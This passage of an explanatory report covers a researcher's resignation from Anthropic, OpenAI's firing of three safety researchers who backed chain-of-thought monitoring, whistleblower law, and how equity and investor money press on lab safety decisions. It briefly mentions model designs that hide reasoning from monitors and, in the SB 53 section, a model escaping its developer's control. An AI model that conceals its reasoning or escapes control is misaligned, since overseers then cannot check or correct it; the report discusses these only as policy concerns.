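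Coxon's warning was about incentives, and he did not accuse Anthropic of a specific failure. He said he had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors, but he feared what pressure to win would do later. His inside knowledge therefore supports the warning less directly than it would support a claim that the company had skipped a test. Colleagues who stayed did make the warning more credible. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Hubinger could evidently say something very similar and keep his job, but the public listened only after Coxon resigned.

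Four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei called for the industry to pace its progress and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The timing doesn't show that Coxon caused these commitments. The publicity surely made silence harder, but the Hugging Face break-in and the July petition had already pushed both companies in that direction. Coxon was himself reacting to the break-in, and resigned days after reading a report on it by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. His clearest effect was on politics. Senator Bernie Sanders cited warnings from the people building AI and promised a bill to pause its development.

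### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had pressed internally for more safety. Korbak and Balesni had led, and Wang had co-written, an influential 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve their ability to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Both men had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was its main technical contact with METR. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team and, according to the three, coined the term "pacing".

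*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what came before. Over the summer, AI researchers were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni helped write a similar proposal inside OpenAI and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he then gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

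On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had exchanged messages with Greenblatt on the encrypted app Signal and had set them to disappear. About a week later OpenAI dismissed all three in separate meetings at the same hour.

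In a public statement printed in full in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had disclosed, and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI told NPR that each had broken policy more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. It has not said what information they mishandled.

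The researchers say they received nothing in writing and deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. They also deny being The Information's source, as does Greenblatt.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, and his use of unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are a common security practice |
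| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, with the implication that he had leaked company secrets | He had permission to speak and removed sensitive details first |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, asked the company to remove it, and reported a sensitive message that she opened by mistake |

In a partial reply, an OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said that OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself, so it is unclear what the company thinks Wang did wrong.

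OpenAI had reason to take leaks seriously. In October police arrested one of its engineers, and prosecutors accused him or her of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026) cites a Reuters report that staff had warned for years about overly broad access to internal documents. An employer also has legal and ethical reasons not to publish its case against former staff. OpenAI had also tolerated open criticism from the researchers it fired. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy to be allowed to say so, according to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* by thezvi, who otherwise leans towards the researchers.

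OpenAI dismissed three leading internal advocates of monitoring and outside scrutiny on the same day, without making a specific, checkable allegation. Korbak had complained internally that METR would not get enough access, while OpenAI's head of safety research wanted to keep outsiders away from its intellectual property. In an earlier case, in April 2024, the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers (reported in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*), and he believes the real cause was a security warning he had sent to the board.

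The two accounts may overlap more than either side acknowledges. If OpenAI's rules on outside contact were unclear, a researcher could have broken one in good faith, and OpenAI, afraid of leaks, could have treated it as betrayal. The researchers wrote that they had acted within the working norms of the time and feared those norms were shifting. A misunderstanding is only a guess, though, and wouldn't account for a serious leak if OpenAI has evidence of one.

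On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, including its Safety and Security Committee. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, to preserve its ability to monitor its most advanced models, and to support open discussion between its safety researchers and those elsewhere. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. That statement is weak evidence about the dismissals, since the company would have had good reason to make it whatever their cause.

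Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported the researchers' warning that the abrupt dismissals were chilling OpenAI's open culture. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. This is plausible, because employees who don't know which rule the three broke can't tell how to avoid breaking it. But the evidence comes almost entirely from the three, and thezvi found that current OpenAI staff weren't commenting at all. They may have been afraid, or simply discreet about a dispute over colleagues' jobs.

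By late November neither side had published evidence that would settle why OpenAI dismissed them. California's attorney general sued the company on 16 November over the Hugging Face incident. The case could make internal documents public, but Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) doesn't mention the dismissals.

The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR, but on the day of the lawsuit it announced agreements with METR and three other assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can receive unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. The terms fall well short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. *OpenAI Somewhat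 Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, notes that the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that none of them has the job of checking whether the company follows its own safety commitments. All three dismissed researchers called the arrangement a retreat. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) agreed, though the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI in a separate case.

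Apollo's terms matter most for employees who want to speak up. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI chooses which staff its assessors may interview, and the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

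### What whistleblower law protects

American law mostly protects employees who report suspected law-breaking through particular channels. California's general whistleblower statute covers reports to a government agency or to someone at the company with the power to investigate. Federal securities law protects reports to the SEC. It also gives employees of listed companies, which now include Anthropic, further protection when they report suspected fraud on shareholders. An engineer who knows that a listed lab has lied to investors about its safety tests may therefore have a strong claim. Employees usually have no claim if they object to a release that is legal but that they consider reckless.

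California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, narrows this gap. It protects employees who report activities they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. A catastrophic risk is one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of the ways the law lists, such as a model helping with biological weapons or escaping its developer's control. The law also protects employees who report violations of SB 53. If employees show that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

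| Right to Warn demand | What SB 53 provides |
| --- | --- |
| No agreements against criticism over risks | Voids contracts that block protected reports, but not all limits on public criticism |
| An anonymous channel to the board, regulators and independent bodies | Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel and brief directors and officers every quarter |
| Freedom to discuss risks in public | Nothing specific |
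| No retaliation for public disclosure once other channels fail | Nothing specific; protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company |

SB 53's whistleblower provisions cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed would probably qualify. Coxon, who worked on pretraining, might not, and most contractors would not. The law does not protect warnings to journalists, the public or a nonprofit such as METR. It might protect a conversation in which Balesni told a board member about a catastrophic danger, but it would not protect messages to Greenblatt. An OpenAI employee who approached one of the embedded assessors would probably have no protection either.

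The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would cover contractors as well as employees nationwide, and it would protect reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI. Workers could take complaints to the Department of Labor and eventually to court, and employers could not make them sign these rights away. The bill would still protect only reports made to regulators, Congress or the employer, so posting concerns on X would remain risky. It does not appear to have passed either chamber.

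Congress could also narrow the existing protection. Wiblin reported that Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal bill that would stop states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans, undergo independent evaluations or report incidents. SB 53 protects employees who report violations of several of these requirements. Even if Congress left the whistleblower section untouched, removing the requirements would leave employees with fewer kinds of violations they could safely report.

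## Competition for researchers and the shares they are paid in

Employees who think their lab is careless about safety can often move to a rival. Frontier labs compete for a small pool of experienced researchers, so they have a commercial reason to care what those researchers think of their safety record. A lab with a good reputation may be able to keep people longer and hire them for less money, because some will accept lower pay for a job they prefer on other grounds. Economists call this difference in pay a compensating differential.

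The saving on pay is probably too small to change a major decision. If 2,000 researchers each accepted $300,000 a year less to work at a lab they consider careful, the lab would save $600 million a year. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to thezvi, so it takes in that much in three or four days. A lab would hardly delay an important model by two months to save that much. Losing the researchers is a bigger threat. Few people have experience of the largest training runs, and if several of them left together over safety, their departure could set the lab back by more time than the delay they had wanted.

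Competition for researchers may also just move them between labs. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a Harvard Law Review chapter from April 2025, points out that people who doubt the warnings about AI can choose less careful companies that pay more. If the worried researchers gather at one lab, that lab probably becomes more careful, but the others lose the staff who would have objected. Whether AI development becomes safer overall then depends a lot on which lab is ahead.

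### Evidence that researchers prefer a careful employer

The economists Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List tested whether a company's social aims help it recruit in a 2019 field experiment, *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*. They set up a real company and advertised data-entry work. Among more than 1,000 job seekers, they varied the wage and whether the company described its work as socially oriented. The description raised the number of applicants by 25%, about as much as a 36% wage increase would have. The people it attracted were also more productive and did better work.

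The economists ran the company themselves, so they could rule out other differences between employers. But their applicants were considering a modest job at an hourly wage. A researcher weighing a lab's safety reputation against $10 million in shares faces a very different choice. The researcher may also doubt the reputation, since every frontier lab claims to take safety seriously.

The best-known figures on moves between labs come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers. In 2025 it reported that Anthropic kept 80% of its staff for at least two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly eleven to one in Anthropic's favour.

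These figures fit the idea that researchers prefer a careful lab, but there are other explanations. If the ratios simply count moves, a lab with four times as many engineers will send four times as many to its rival even if engineers at both are equally keen to switch. Money could also explain many of the moves. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $350 billion in November, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025), so people who joined early made large gains. SignalFire itself credited Anthropic's autonomy, open debate and flexible working, and didn't single out safety.

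More recent evidence also leaves it unclear how many employees stay for the mission and how many for their shares. When Anthropic listed its shares, Andrew Benson, who runs the share marketplace Hill, said the company had lost very few employees and that staff understood what they could give up by leaving (IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*). Applicants' motives are just as hard to separate. Fortune (2026) reported that some candidates were spending more than $4,000 on coaching to get into Anthropic, and the founder of one coaching company said the higher salary justified the expense.

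Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September, is a clearer case, though only one. He had joined Anthropic for its safety reputation, according to The State of AI, which drew on his Wall Street Journal interview. A lab that recruits through its safety reputation will employ more people who are prepared to leave if it falls short. The risk of losing them may put more pressure on its managers than any saving on pay.

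### What rivals offer instead

In the summer of 2025 Mark Zuckerberg tried to hire top researchers and executives from Meta's rivals. He offered some of them packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and in rare cases $1 billion, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History*. More than 20 people left OpenAI for Meta, including Shengjia Zhao, who helped create ChatGPT. In August OpenAI gave some of its technical staff one-off bonuses, a few worth millions.

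OpenAI's share-based pay for 2025 averaged about $1.5 million for each of roughly 4,000 employees, or about $6 billion in total. The Wall Street Journal found that share-based pay averaged about 6% of revenue at 18 other large technology companies in the year before they went public, whereas OpenAI's was on course to reach 46%. Paying in shares takes no cash away from safety work, but it reduces every existing owner's percentage stake, so the company has to grow faster for their holdings to keep the same value.

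Amodei said that summer that Meta had hired relatively few people from Anthropic. He had refused to match its individual offers because he thought it unfair to pay one person many times more than an equally skilled colleague. If Meta did hire relatively few, Anthropic's mission may have helped it keep staff despite offers from a much richer company. But Amodei had an obvious interest in saying this, and his staff may also have stayed because their shares were rising fast.

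Researchers want computing power as well as money. Zuckerberg told The Information in July 2025 that recruits used to ask how large their role would be, but now asked for the fewest people reporting to them and the most chips. Promising chips to recruits can leave safety teams with too few for their experiments. Leike had complained a year earlier that safety work at OpenAI was short of computing power.

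Employers can also attract researchers by letting them publish. In a 2004 study, the economist Scott Stern compared job offers that the same young biologists had received from different employers. The employers who let scientists pursue and publish their own research offered lower pay, which suggests that scientists will give up money for that freedom. AI labs have reason to limit publication, because papers might help competitors. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back some papers for this reason, and that this frustrated some of its researchers.

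The effect of publishing on safety depends on the paper's subject. A published method for making models more capable speeds up every lab, but one for monitoring models helps them all be safer. A lab could therefore attract safety researchers by promising to let them publish, without giving up much. Stern's method would give better evidence about safety reputations than counting how many researchers move between labs, but nobody appears to have applied it to researchers with offers from several frontier labs.

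Competition has also made it a little easier to quit. OpenAI recently told staff that it would drop its rule that no equity vests during the first six months. It presumably wanted to attract recruits, but a new employee who is alarmed by what they find can now leave without losing all the equity they have earned.

### The superstakeholder argument

Staff who are paid in shares have a reason to want the company to grow. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that this incentive has made staff a threat to the safety missions of OpenAI and Anthropic.

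In a 2017 paper, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the term amoral drift for the tendency of listed companies to shed social commitments under market pressure. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a clean company because it plans to raise profits by polluting. A shareholder with 100 of a billion shares knows that their decision won't determine whether the bid succeeds, so they may take the money even if they would prefer the company to stay clean. The directors expect this and start polluting first, so that no bidder can promise higher profits and replace them. Hart and Zingales suggested giving more power to boards or a controlling owner, so that small shareholders' choices would matter less.

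OpenAI and Anthropic both insulated their boards in this way, but the chapter argues that they guarded against the wrong people. A young company usually can't pay scarce researchers and suppliers enough in cash, so it pays them partly in equity. This creates "superstakeholders", the chapter's term for employees or suppliers whom the company can't do without and who also hold a large stake in its profits. The chapter's main example of such a supplier is Microsoft, which invested in OpenAI and supplied its computing power.

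Ordinary shareholders want profit but can't stop the company's work. Ordinary employees can if they act together, but they gain little from higher profits and could lose their jobs if a gamble fails. Superstakeholders, who are both employees and shareholders, want the profit and have the power to stop the company's work. Fear of losing their jobs hardly restrains AI researchers, because another lab would soon hire them.

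The chapter's evidence comes mostly from OpenAI. In February 2024 the company completed a deal that let staff sell shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. (The chapter calls this an increase of nearly 300%, but it is about 176%.) Staff had few chances to sell before then. During the crisis of November 2023, outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considering marking their value down to zero. The employees who demanded Altman's return therefore had a lot of money at risk.

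That gives them a motive, but the chapter can't show that they acted on it. It "can only speculate" about how the board misjudged the staff, and it infers the staff's anxiety about money from what they owned. They could also have signed the letter out of loyalty to Altman, anger at a board that wouldn't explain itself, or pressure from colleagues who had already signed. About 96% of staff signed, presumably including people who had joined too recently to have much vested equity. Comparing the order in which people signed with the equity each of them held would make the motives easier to separate, but nobody has published such a comparison.

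The chapter also argues that equity makes employees more willing to take risks, but this depends on the kind of equity. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price. If that price is $83 and the shares trade at $83, the holder gains when the shares rise and can decline to buy when they fall, so a gamble looks attractive. Anthropic's staff can buy at an average of $2.91. Their options lose almost a dollar for every dollar the share price drops, so they have good reason to fear a disaster that would ruin the company. They have much less financial reason to fear harm that falls mainly on outsiders or happens after they have sold.

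The chapter's main remedy is to tie pay to safety. A lab could promise employees more shares if it met its safety goals, and fewer if it had accidents. The chapter recommends that an outside referee measure this, rather than a board that might itself drift away from safety. The referee would be modelled on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the company's directors. Timing is harder to fix. If employees receive their shares after three years, they lose nothing under the scheme when a model they built causes a disaster in the sixth year, but if the lab makes everyone wait ten years, recruits will probably go elsewhere.

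Labs could also raise money from investors who accept lower returns for the sake of the mission, and pay staff in cash. According to the chapter, there are probably too few of these investors. But the argument depends on labs being short of cash, which Anthropic no longer is. thezvi reports that it held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, or roughly $25 million per employee. It could pay staff far more in cash, although it has also promised enormous sums for computing power, and cash wouldn't give people the same reason to stay as shares do.

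### What Anthropic's staff own

Anthropic's listing created superstakeholders on a much larger scale than OpenAI's 2024 share sale. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* put the combined equity of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026) explained how to calculate that figure from the company's filing, by multiplying the number of shares it had promised to staff by the $83 offer price.

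| Type of equity | Shares | Value at $83 | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Options | 1.77 billion | $147 billion | Holders pay $2.91 a share on average |
| Restricted stock units (promised shares) | 1.03 billion | $85 billion | Holders had not yet met the service requirement when the company listed |

The average is about $44 million per employee. According to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026), the total does not include the seven founders. If it had included their stakes, worth about $20 billion each, the average for everyone else would have been only about $17 million. This can be checked against Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which reports that each founder holds roughly 240 million shares, of which only about 2.8 million are options or stock units. For all seven founders, these options and units are worth about $1.6 billion, less than 1% of the $232 billion total.

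The average is still a poor guide to what a typical employee owns. It leaves out shares that staff already bought with their options, and it may count former employees' options. Early staff also own far more than recent ones. Options that Anthropic granted through 2023 cost an average of 52 cents a share, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, and the company has grown since the end of 2024, when it had about 940 employees. Hill estimates that about 600 employees hold more than $100 million each and about 5,100 hold more than $1 million. These estimates come from a model, and Reuters could not verify them.

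When the company listed, roughly three-fifths of the $232 billion still depended on employees staying. Option holders had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September, of which about $73 billion had vested. The stock units had not vested.

Staff also could not quickly turn their vested shares into cash. Employees other than the founders could sell a tenth of their holdings on the first day, and can sell up to another 35% once the company publishes its results for 2026. Some had sold shares earlier. In May 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20% of the holdings of employees who had worked there for at least two years, capped at $2 million each (The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*).

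### One employee's choice

An employee with $17 million in shares at the offer price would lose $850,000 on paper if a delay for safety tests lowered the share price by 5%. That holding is well below the average but may be fairly typical, since Hill's estimates imply that more than half of the staff hold over $10 million. The staff as a whole would lose about $11.6 billion on paper, so some may be unhappy with a colleague who successfully argues for the delay.

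The employee loses money only if the price is still down when they sell. Suppose they plan to sell 35% of their shares after the annual results and keep the rest for years. If the price is still 5% lower at the sale but then recovers, they lose about $300,000. Staff's financial reason to oppose a delay is therefore strongest shortly before they are allowed to sell.

One employee rarely decides alone whether to delay, and shares put the most financial pressure on the people whose advice matters most. If a delay would lower the value of an employee's shares by $850,000, and signing a petition raises the chance of a delay by one percentage point, the expected cost of signing is $8,500, which a worried multimillionaire could easily accept. If the head of a safety team holds the same shares and can raise the chance by 50 points, the expected cost of speaking up is $425,000.

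The share price also moves a lot for other reasons. It opened at $111.50 on 19 November and had dropped below the offer price by the following Tuesday, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. The employee's holding would have fallen from about $22.8 million to less than $17 million in under a week, without any delay to a model. People used to swings of that size may worry less about losing $850,000.

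Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that such large stakes could influence how Anthropic's staff approach safety decisions. The size of the stakes makes his concern plausible, especially for senior staff, but the shares have not traded long enough for anyone to tell whether they have had this effect.

### Wealth, pledges and the freedom to leave

If three-fifths of this employee's $17 million has not vested, they would forfeit $10.2 million by resigning, twelve times their paper loss from the delay. They would still keep $6.8 million before tax, enough for most people to live on without another job. As more of their shares vest, they lose less by leaving, so Anthropic's hold on its early staff will weaken unless it keeps giving them new shares.

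Marcelo Ballve of the research firm Sacra told Reuters that he expects Anthropic to reserve equity for top recruits in future. If he is right, superstakeholders will become a smaller group but even harder to replace.

Some people leave despite the financial cost. Coxon gave up all his unvested shares, and Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth. These cases show that equity does not keep everyone quiet, but not how many others stayed quiet because of it.

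Many of Anthropic's shareholders also plan to give much of their money away. All seven founders have pledged 80% of their wealth. Fortune (2026) reported the pledge in January and cited an estimate of $3.7 billion for each founder. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* puts the pledge's value at the offer price at $112 billion. The pledge is not binding, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

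Anthropic also encourages its staff to donate. Employees who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company adds three times as much. Those who joined later can pledge up to a quarter, which the company matches one for one.

A pledge makes an employee's own wealth depend less on the share price, but it may give them an unselfish reason to want a high price. Suppose an early employee with $17 million in vested shares pledges half of them and, with the company's match, charities will receive $34 million. If Anthropic matches in shares, a 5% fall in the price means $1.7 million less for causes the employee cares about, twice what a colleague with the same shares and no pledge would lose. A donor who thinks of that money as lives saved could be quite reluctant to accept a delay.

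On the other hand, many of Anthropic's donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the money available and treats the dangers of advanced AI as a leading concern. They may be more willing than other investors to accept a lower share price. They also have more formal influence than their colleagues. Anthropic gives employees special votes on certain company matters, and thezvi found that it allocates them almost entirely by the number of shares each person has pledged to charity.

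OpenAI was slower to let its staff donate shares. It held donation rounds in 2021 and 2022 but did not hold another until November 2025, about 18 months later than planned, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025). Staff had pressed for another round for years, and Anthropic's matching scheme gave OpenAI a further reason to offer something similar, which it could do without changing how it built or tested its models.

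## Investors' demands and the money labs have promised to pay

Investors can pressure a lab by threatening to withhold money, and that threat is strongest when the lab spends more than it earns. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that OpenAI took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, based on accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron published and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI's operating loss was about $400 million a week. Investors who cover such losses can ask for something in return. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab are less exposed to this pressure because their parent companies can pay for AI out of advertising profits.

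Investors can affect safety without mentioning it. They can ask for faster growth or a different corporate structure, which makes an extra month of testing harder for managers to justify. Sometimes investors write the demand into the contract. More often, managers know they will need another funding round in a year and avoid anything that might put investors off.

Board seats give investors less influence at the frontier labs than at most start-ups. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside investor, had only an observer's seat on its board and gave that up in 2024 amid antitrust concerns.

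Shareholders can also sue, but a suit demanding a faster release would probably fail, because courts rarely overrule business decisions that directors made carefully and without a conflict of interest. Shareholders of a public benefit corporation can sue if they think its directors have balanced profit and purpose badly. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* says that Delaware limits these suits to holders of at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million is about 24,000 shares, so many funds would qualify, but members of the public who fear the company's models would not.

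### How a company with well-meaning owners turns dirty

Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, use a numerical example to illustrate the takeover argument behind amoral drift. A company can earn $100 by operating cleanly and harming nobody, or $150 by operating in a dirty way that does $60 of damage to outsiders, for a net gain to society of only $90.

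They assume that shareholders care about the damage only when they feel responsible for it. Let λ stand for how much a shareholder cares, from 0 for someone who is indifferent to 1 for someone who counts a dollar of damage to strangers as a dollar of their own. A shareholder with a vote on the matter chooses the clean way if

100 > 150 − 60λ

which means that λ must be above 5/6. Suppose that every shareholder cares at least that much. A takeover can still make the company dirty:

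1. Investors expect the company to stay clean, so its shares are worth $100 in total.
2. A bidder who cares only about money offers to buy any shares at a price that values the company at, say, $120. He announces that if he gets more than half, he will force the remaining shareholders to sell at $110.
3. Each shareholder owns too little to decide the outcome, so none of them feels responsible for it. If the bid fails, those who sold at $120 can buy back in at $100. If it succeeds, they get $120 and avoid being forced out at $110.
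4. They all sell. The bidder switches to the dirty way and makes a profit of $30.
5. Directors who see this coming choose the dirty way themselves, before a bidder can replace them.

Nobody has a similar financial reason to buy a dirty company and clean it up, because a buyer would have to pay at least $150 for a company that would be worth $100 once clean. Hart and Zingales therefore expect listed companies to drift toward dirty choices. At a frontier lab, the dirty choice might be to release a model now instead of testing it for two more months.

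Hart and Zingales think the takeover threat has weakened. Delaware law now makes it difficult to force out the remaining shareholders at a much lower price. Many companies can also use a poison pill, a defence that lets other shareholders buy new shares cheaply if a bidder's stake grows too large. In practice the bidder then has to win a shareholder vote, and people who vote do feel responsible. Hart and Zingales think some drift persists because directors and fund managers wrongly believe the law obliges them to maximise the share price.

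### Why founder control changes the argument

The argument fits a founder-controlled lab less well because a hostile bid can't succeed there. Anthropic warns in its filing that public investors could not override its management or its trust even if they all favoured a takeover, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation*. Hart and Zingales cite Google and Facebook as companies whose founders kept voting control.

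Founder control protects whatever the founder wants, though. If Zuckerberg or Musk prefers speed, his votes protect that preference from more cautious shareholders. A founder who prefers caution may still need outside money to keep competing.

Competition also affects how much profit owners give up by behaving well, and Hart and Zingales find that it doesn't always drive out good behaviour. Suppose a factory makes 10 units at a cost of $5 each if it is dirty and $8 each if it is clean. When the units sell for $10, the factory earns $50 if it is dirty and $20 if it is clean, so the owners give up $30 by keeping it clean. If competition pushes the price down to $7, a dirty factory earns $20, while a clean one would lose money and shuts down. Acting on their conscience now costs the owners only $20, but it means closing the factory.

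This example assumes many small producers. If there are only two, a clean company may lose its whole market to a dirty rival. The rival might then do more damage than the clean company would have done by turning dirty itself. Hart and Zingales leave open whether it is acceptable to do harm that someone else would otherwise do. Frontier labs face a similar question, because there are few of them and each can argue that a more careless rival would take its place.

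### The conditions on OpenAI's funding

OpenAI's funding agreements contained the clearest investor demands on a frontier lab. Until 2025, OpenAI capped what its investors could earn, at up to 100 times their investment for the earliest ones. Any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company.

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Reuters reported that investors could take their money back or renegotiate the valuation if OpenAI failed to restructure and remove the cap on their returns within two years. In March 2025 OpenAI announced a larger round of up to $40 billion, led by the Japanese investment company SoftBank. SoftBank said the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year, a cut roughly equal to OpenAI's operating loss in 2025.

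OpenAI completed the restructuring and ended the cap in October 2025, two months before SoftBank's deadline. The demand came before the change, and the contracts link the two. OpenAI also wanted to restructure for its own reasons, because it expected to need far more capital and the cap made its shares less attractive. But the deadline gave it a strong reason to finish in 2025.

Investors got only part of what OpenAI first proposed. The original plan would also have ended the nonprofit's control of the business, but OpenAI dropped that part in May 2025 after objections from former staff and civic groups and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. SoftBank still paid in full, so it evidently cared more about its share of the profits than about who appointed the directors.

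None of the reported conditions concerned testing, computing power for safety research or release dates. If the restructuring affected safety spending, it did so indirectly, by giving investors more to gain from growth and by changing what the nonprofit could do.

A lab can also make demands of investors when they are eager to fund it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* mentions that during the 2024 round, OpenAI asked investors not to fund five other AI start-ups. One was Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever had founded to work on safety without commercial pressure.

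### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Of that, $72.4 billion came from notes that investors could exchange for shares, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic's valuation rose, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss to the company. Its operating loss for the half-year was $693 million, though it made an operating profit of almost $1 billion in the second quarter.

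Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic no longer needs investors to cover large operating losses. It needs money for the computing power it has agreed to buy, and those commitments grew quickly as the listing approached. They totaled $518 billion over the coming years in a September draft prospectus, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*. In October, Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* cited a newer draft with more than $600 billion in commitments and another $150 billion under negotiation, about $750 billion altogether. Roughly $450 billion of that was for cloud contracts that Anthropic could not cancel.

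Anthropic has promised to pay roughly $900 billion in total, according to its final prospectus as reported in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author but links to the filing. About $70.7 billion of that is due in the 12 months from the end of September. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or $67.2 billion a year at that rate, slightly less than those payments alone.

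The listing has made that first year much easier to pay for. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from the public and $26 billion in a private sale to chip and cloud companies. The public part rose to $93.5 billion when the banks running the offering used their option to buy more shares. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion after fees and payments to existing shareholders who sold. That would cover the whole $70.7 billion and leave about $46 billion, on top of the cash it already held.

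The later years look more demanding. If the remaining $830 billion or so came due evenly over nine years, Anthropic would owe about $92 billion a year for computing and infrastructure, before paying staff. That is over a third more than its current annual revenue.

Anthropic owes most of this money whether or not it releases a model on time, so the bills are not a cost of delay. During a delay, it can also use the chips to serve existing customers or run safety experiments. The contracts still create pressure because Anthropic signed them expecting its revenue to keep growing quickly. A lab that owes $92 billion can withstand a bad year less easily than a lab with few fixed bills. It has to find the money somehow, and a stronger model is the obvious way to earn it.

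### What the prospectus told investors about safety

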